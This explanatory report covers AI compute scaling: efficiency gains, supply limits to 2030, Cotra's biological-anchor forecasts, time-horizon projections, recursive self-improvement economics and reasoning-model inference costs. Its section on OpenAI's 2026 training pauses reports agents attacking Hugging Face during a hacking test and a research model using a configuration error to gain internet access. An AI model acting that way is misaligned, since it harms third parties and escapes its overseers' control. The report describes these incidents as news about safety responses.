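Improvements that save more compute at larger scales, such as the transformer's over the LSTM, seem to account for much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier estimates implied for 2012 to 2023. By removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the lost efficiency, they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed a further gain of less than tenfold to improvements described in other papers.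 They could explain most of the rest only by extrapolating to large models, which brought the total to about 6,900-fold. If they are right, people training small models have gained far less from better algorithms than the earlier estimates suggest, and this source of improvement would weaken if compute stopped growing.

Finding new methods also takes compute. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that these experiments have to come before a large run, because the run is worthwhile only if the algorithm is right. Grok 4 may be an example of a large run that lacked the right algorithm. It had more pretraining data than any other model at the time, but evaluators did not find it markedly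 better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers blamed a lack of algorithmic improvements.

### Supply limits up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and examined whether that growth could continue. The rate was higher than that of mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold a year) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold). The study estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

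| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^31 | 200 to 100,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 |

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the main obstacles, The Decoder reported. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take only threefold growth a year from Grok 4. At fivefold growth, developers would reach it in the spring of 2029 and get to about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, more than Epoch AI thought even a network of sites could power. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI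 still judged that existing trends could continue until then, but its 2024 figures don't support that for fivefold growth.

**Power.** The 2024 study's single-site estimate is based on campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts. By late 2026 the largest sites were approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, so developers would probably have to spread it over several sites. According to the 2024 study, a company could get much more electricity by paying for new power stations and planning three to five years ahead.

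Construction has been faster than some expected. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier argued that long construction times would slow the growth of compute, and gave the example of Meta's Hyperion data centre, which was expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is nearly two years ahead of the earlier date, though planned dates can slip.

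The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the compute used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, that run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year.

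The leading companies have some room to increase their training compute faster than world supply grows. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a third of that went into training, which is roughly training's share of AI power worldwide, then OpenAI's training used 3 to 5% of the total. A company that acquired half of all AI compute and put half of its share into one run would use 25%, five to eight times as much. If the share used for training doubled every year, it would reach that level in 2028. The largest run could then grow only as fast as supply, unless it also ran for longer. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a 100-fold saving in compute would equal 5 years of growth instead of 2.9.

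In 2024, the study identified constraints on chip output in the production of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and in the step that joins the two in one package. Newer evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, which suggests that these improved faster than arithmetic speed. But demand for chips still exceeded supply. In May, the institute's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla had estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chips that serve users are unavailable for training, so this shortage can slow training even while chip production grows.

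**Data.** At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, about 25 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. The 2024 study estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030. That range includes images, video, audio and repeated use of the same text, so a developer with only text might fall short.

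A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that natural text will run out at about the time compute growth slows. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that repeating the first six years of scaling after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Reinforcement learning could ease the text shortage, because it needs tasks with checkable answers more than new text, but the essay argues that it may mostly bring out abilities the model already acquired from text. The faster rise of the ECI since 2024 doesn't show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, since drawing out existing ones would also raise scores for a time.

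**Communication delay.** At each training step, the network processes a batch of text and the chips exchange results before adjusting the weights, so the next step cannot start until this one ends. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only slightly beyond a certain size. If the largest useful batch is 10 million tokens, the 820 trillion tokens above would take 82 million steps, and a nine-month run would allow 0.29 seconds for each. Once communication delays between chips filled that time, adding more chips would not help. This is the most distant of the four limits, and even its lowest estimate is 6,000 times the training compute of Grok 4.

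The useful length of a training run is also limited, because beyond some point a longer run does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends, unless developers add chips faster. Without that third, fivefold growth would become about 2.9-fold.

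Companies have so far kept paying for the growth, despite the doubts of Thompson and colleagues. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost 200 billion dollars and need 9 gigawatts. It expected power to be a tighter constraint than capital, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

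Funding nevertheless looks less secure than it did then. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

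Cost has also limited who can train models at the frontier, but models trained with a given amount of compute soon become common. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which makes the frontier difficult to reach from there. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, half of what GPT-4 used, and it projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

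### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" for safety reasons. The previous month, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also reports preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the level OpenAI classes as critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its monitoring and its research environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

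OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

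Extra chips would not have sped up the paused work during those weeks, so compute was not its bottleneck. The two pauses probably had little effect on the overall pace. They lasted 25 days in total, and if OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about one point on the ECI at the recent rate. But OpenAI said the August pause "did not halt all research". OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but by mid-November it had released a successor, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

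GPT-5's smaller training run may be the more important case. OpenAI had the compute for a larger one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use much more compute productively after pretraining, and competition left it little time to find out. The constraint was knowledge of how to train, which researchers gain through experiments that also need compute. Safety work could become a similar constraint if the pauses grow longer, and OpenAI has warned that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor".

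## Forecasts of advanced AI that treat compute as the constraint

Projections of compute supply estimate how large a training run developers could afford in a given year. To predict when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute the system would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in 2020. She released it as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numerical estimates were still changing.

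### The biological anchors

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated compute as the constraint partly because, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report, many successful network designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Compute is also easier to measure than data or ideas.

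She first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question can be interpreted in several ways, so she made six estimates, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10^27 FLOP by direct calculation. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. She assumed that 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.

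Three more anchors start from a neural network that performs as much computation per second as the brain. Scaling laws give the number of training examples for a network of that size. The length of each example depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions, one sentence may be enough. For a model that manages a company, it might take months of events. She measured this in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, for a reader). The calculation is then

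training compute = compute per subjective second × examples × subjective seconds per example

A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times the compute. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor uses the same calculation with a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
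|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All ancestors since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

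Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

Next she projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain that varied by anchor. At these rates, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows about 2.5-fold a year.

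Combining the requirement with the projection gives a probability for each year. In Cotra's forecast, the chance that a transformative model would be affordable was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought these probabilities were too high for early dates, because the forecast left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

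At Cotra's rates, a tenfold cut in the compute requirement would bring the forecast date forward by about 2.6 years. That is a substantial gain, although a tenfold cut is small compared with the spread among her anchors, whose medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive around 2010. He argued that the compute a task needs depends on the algorithm, and nobody yet knew the algorithm for general intelligence. Counting the operations in brains describes what one biological process used, but doesn't determine what a different process on a computer would need.

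Cotra's approach partly addresses this, because if training one enormous model would work, the compute it needs is a rough upper limit on the compute required, and a more efficient method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky agreed that her dates were probably too late, and expected new methods to arrive before brute force became affordable. But he denied that the limit was reliable, because developers who don't understand how to build such a system might waste far more compute than biology used.

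His argument matters for the symbolic proposal because a new kind of method could change the compute requirement by a factor that no trend in neural-network efficiency would predict. The method could as easily raise the requirement as lower it, and his argument gives no way to estimate the factor.

A commenter on Cotra's post defended the framework as broader than a forecast about compute. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This makes the framework adaptable, but it can also produce nearly any date, so the case for a particular date depends on the inputs.

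The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result followed from her assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. If compute becomes cheap enough, even a method as wasteful as re-running evolution becomes affordable. He added that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

Cotra herself had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. In the paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist. She also thought such a model might need progress on several separate problems.

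### How the assumptions compared with events

Within two years, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to about 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower threshold for what counts as transformative, the prospect of training on short horizons, and faster progress than she had expected. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which gave a median of 2043.

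Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a fuller comparison, drawing on a 2025 review in which John Crox checked the assumptions against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and chip prices, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was about algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the two forecasts.

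Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the AlexNet study had measured, but this explains only about 30% of the error on algorithms, measured in logarithms. The study's own rate of 1.7-fold a year was also too low. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, with little left to improve, while methods for frontier models were still improving quickly. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains appear at large scale.

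Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Grok 4 provides a rough check on the lifetime anchor. It was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with the methods of 2020 if efficiency tripled each year for five years. That is 12 times the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the world, so the anchor was probably too low. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from July 2025, it would reach the short-horizon median in spring 2028 and the medium-horizon median in autumn 2030.

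The new date shows only when developers would reach 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Whether that is enough, as the medium-horizon anchor estimates, remains as uncertain as it was in 2020. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. But "horizon" here refers to the amount of data behind each training signal, not the length of task a finished model can do. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a very short horizon, and they can now do work that takes hours. This is evidence that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra first assumed.

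If compute grew 10.7-fold a year, cutting the compute requirement tenfold would bring the forecast date forward by slightly less than one year, instead of 2.6 years.

Later forecasters still estimate a compute requirement but no longer derive it from biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute needed for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. It bases this estimate on measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

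### What a slowdown in compute would do

Those measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI agents. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

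Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective training compute, and makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments. Once growth has settled down, this gives

growth in efficiency = 0.95 × growth in experiment compute

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

Growth here means growth in the logarithm. The value of 0.95 comes from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The value of 0.454 comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which Meta and Alibaba trained with nearly the same methods at each size. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

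Almost half of that loss comes from the indirect effect of slower compute growth on algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about 26%. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled an intermediate case in which algorithmic progress depends on both human researchers and experiments. In that case, if the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the horizon's growth slows by about 45%.

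The projection uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, as reported by The Information. In those forecasts, spending rises at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On this path, agents can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. They reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

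The comparison within model families offers modest support. A straight line with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 results, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But the largest models fell slightly below the line. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens with scale, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

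Strict proportionality fits recent history less well. Astral Codex Ten notes that the time-horizon trend steepened around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The ECI also accelerated then, but the growth of training compute did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumed that the time horizon doubles every 170 days rather than every seven months, and estimated that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. It expected compute growth to start slowing near the end of that period. A new training method can evidently raise the horizon by more than expected from compute growth, though this may be a one-time gain.

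In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold would multiply the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. With the horizon doubling every seven months, that gain equals almost 11 months of progress, or about 21 months if compute growth had already halved. If the method also cut the compute needed for experiments tenfold, algorithms would improve too, and the horizon would eventually be about 7.7 times longer.

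### Experiments as a limit on automated research

These projections leave out AI systems that do AI research themselves. If such systems could replace human researchers, better algorithms would let developers run more of them on the same chips, and these systems would then find still better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to cause an "intelligence explosion" without any new hardware. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so even a million automated researchers might achieve very little without compute for experiments.

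How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how far a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises the amount of compute per worker by 2%. Economists often combine two inputs, here compute K and research labour L, as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

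F is the effective research effort, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits F however much of the other is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, the inputs are equally important, and automation then multiplies its labour by 100. The table compares its research effort with and without a method that lets each experiment run on a tenth of the compute.

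| σ | 100× labour | 100× labour, experiments 10× cheaper | Gain from the cheaper experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 43 | 1.4× |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18 | 9.2× |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10× |

With σ at 0.5, extra labour alone cannot raise the effort above 2. Saving compute therefore helps most when automated research would otherwise stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms had responded by using far more of it per employee, so compute and labor looked like substitutes.

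Their second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper. This model gives an estimate of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are perfect complements.

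The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that research returns outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires better algorithms to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause one, which they consider fairly implausible.

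The data cannot determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm and year. As a result, the regression in the second model, which also controls for training compute, can only measure how the number of employees varied with prices. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, nine times as much as went to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

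Under the second model, a general efficiency gain also has limited effect. If a method makes every training run ten times more efficient and the laboratory uses the gain to build a better frontier model, testing an idea at that frontier still takes the same share of its compute. The laboratory can run more experiments only if it keeps its frontier model at the old level or learns to draw conclusions from smaller experiments.

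Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided estimating σ directly. They calculated whether the feedback loop is strong enough for AI progress to accelerate with people, chips and other outside inputs held constant. The condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log compute > 1

The estimated return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort each grew roughly threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. Epoch AI's data imply a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

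To see how close AI systems are to this, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Claude's ECI score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, and progress would slow down without more inputs. They think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

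Their conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, the same input that undermined Cotra's forecast. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts this rate at tenfold a year for all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

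A tenfold cut in compute needs would add about 15 ECI points by this calibration, or slightly over a year of progress at the recent rate. If each point continued to raise research productivity by 9%, research would become about 3.7 times as productive. That assumes the saving applies to all the compute involved and to all the abilities in the index.

Human work could also remain a constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out compute for experiments and treats research tasks as complements. In its model, better technology increases the AI research input from each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A compute saving that didn't extend what AI could do would bring only the first benefit, and the tasks left to people would limit research.

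Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure substitution directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have to be precise, because in the two-input example above, doubling the staff alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2.

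## Reasoning models and the cost of running them

Forecasts like Cotra's count the compute needed to build a model. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model. Reasoning models have made inference much more expensive. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, so a direct answer of 200 tokens takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem, including its intermediate steps, on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its May 2025 version used about 23,000. The philosopher Toby Ord gives these figures in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). At the same compute per token, an answer of 23,000 tokens takes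 115 times as much compute as the direct one.

Developers can also raise accuracy by sampling many answers to the same question. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, 7 attempts give a 52% chance and 22 attempts give 90%. Something then has to pick out the right answer. A proof checker can do this reliably, but a vote among the answers works only if the right one is the most common.

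Agents use even more tokens, because they call the model again after every action and send it the full record so far. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record has 200,000 tokens, but the model has received about 10 million tokens of input. Providers store the results of processing earlier input and charge less when that cached input is sent again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Cached input made up 90 to 94% of the tokens but 27 to 38% of the cost. The agents' output was about 3% of the tokens and at least half the cost.

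In the same experiments, agents solved most of the tasks nearly every time at any level of reasoning, so longer reasoning mainly added cost. One exception was a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Given the original bug report, the agent fixed it 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. But when the agent was given ten specifications of the same task that were more structured than the report, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a better specification helped as much as the extra reasoning.

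### What ten more percentage points cost

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts showing how accuracy on the AIME rose with inference compute and with the compute used in reinforcement learning (RL). Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the slopes of both. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grew 100-fold, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so each additional 10 points took about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) as much inference compute. RL compute was half as effective, since a 100-fold increase raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times the RL compute.

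The table applies these slopes to a model that answers half of its questions correctly at a cost of 1 dollar each. The last column shows how much RL compute would have to grow to achieve the same gain without more inference.

| Accuracy | Inference cost per question | Cost of each additional correct answer | RL compute instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | | 1× |
| 60% | $2.15 | $12 | 4.6× |
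| 70% | $4.64 | $25 | 22× |
| 80% | $10.00 | $54 | 100× |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% costs an extra $5.36 per question and yields one more correct answer per ten questions, so each additional correct answer costs about $54.

Ord found about the same inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC puzzles. Other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope. The logarithmic shape could arise if, for example, equal numbers of questions take 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve, because each tenfold increase in tokens would then add the same number of correct answers.

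The straight line has to bend before it reaches 100%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to many models' results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On such a curve, if going from 50% to 60% multiplies the cost by 2.15, going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by about 4.6.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

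In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce the text of successful attempts. Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from letting the model use longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor, which was probably the model Anthropic started from. When answers were the same length, RL had improved accuracy only a little. Most of the gain came from using about 30 times as much reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model.

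Increasing reinforcement learning (RL) at first added little to total training compute because developers had used so little of it. If o1's RL took 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, total training compute rose by only about 9%. xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5.

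Ord then estimates the compute needed to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier work, including a study of board games, suggests that matching this step through inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching the step through RL takes a million times as much RL compute. A million times Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^32 FLOP, or 2,500 times the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

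In the essay on RL's inefficiency, Ord offers an explanation based on information. During pretraining, each token carries at most about 16 bits of information, enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model predicts text well, this falls to about 3 bits. In RL on tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded. If attempts succeed with probability p, each result carries

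H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so raising the reliability of a skill the model already has is especially inefficient. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that uses a million tokens, the maximum is 0.000001 bits per token, 3 million times less than in pretraining.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the text on the web is of little value, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always useful. Scoring partial success would provide more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few. A proof checker that identifies the faulty step would also give more detailed feedback than pass or fail.

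Since RL has clearly worked despite this, Ord hypothesizes that the missing information limits the breadth of what models learn rather than the depth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If reasoning models follow the same pattern, their progress on mathematics and code will carry over less to other work than earlier gains from pretraining did.

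### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that where a model can already solve a task with enough inference, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL. It also agrees that harder tasks tend to need longer outputs, and that developers can't spread the cost of inference over users as they can the cost of training. But it adds that RL lets models do some tasks that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference.

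The reply's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

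Epoch AI attributes the fall to better chips, more efficient ways of running models, more concise reasoning, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. It notes that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do particularly well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend. A model below some minimum size probably can't be a good general agent.

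The logarithmic return to inference is the best supported of Ord's premises, because it appears in models from two developers and on several tests. The 10,000-fold figure for RL is much weaker. Ord had already answered Epoch AI's objection that the original chart had no numbers on its compute axis, by finding a labelled version which confirmed that the axis covered a 100-fold range. A better objection is that the training curves all come from one developer and one mathematics competition. Epoch AI also points to a smaller-scale experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope Ord measured would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

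Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether the burden will last, partly because they are discussing different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of each new ability when it first appears, and Epoch AI with the cost of the same ability later. The price data suggest that both are right.

### How fast prices have fallen

An earlier Epoch AI study used six benchmarks to track, over three years, how fast the price per token fell for models that matched or beat a milestone model's score. GPT-3, for instance, cost 60 dollars per million tokens in late 2021. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 2 dollars and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Depending on the benchmark and the score, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

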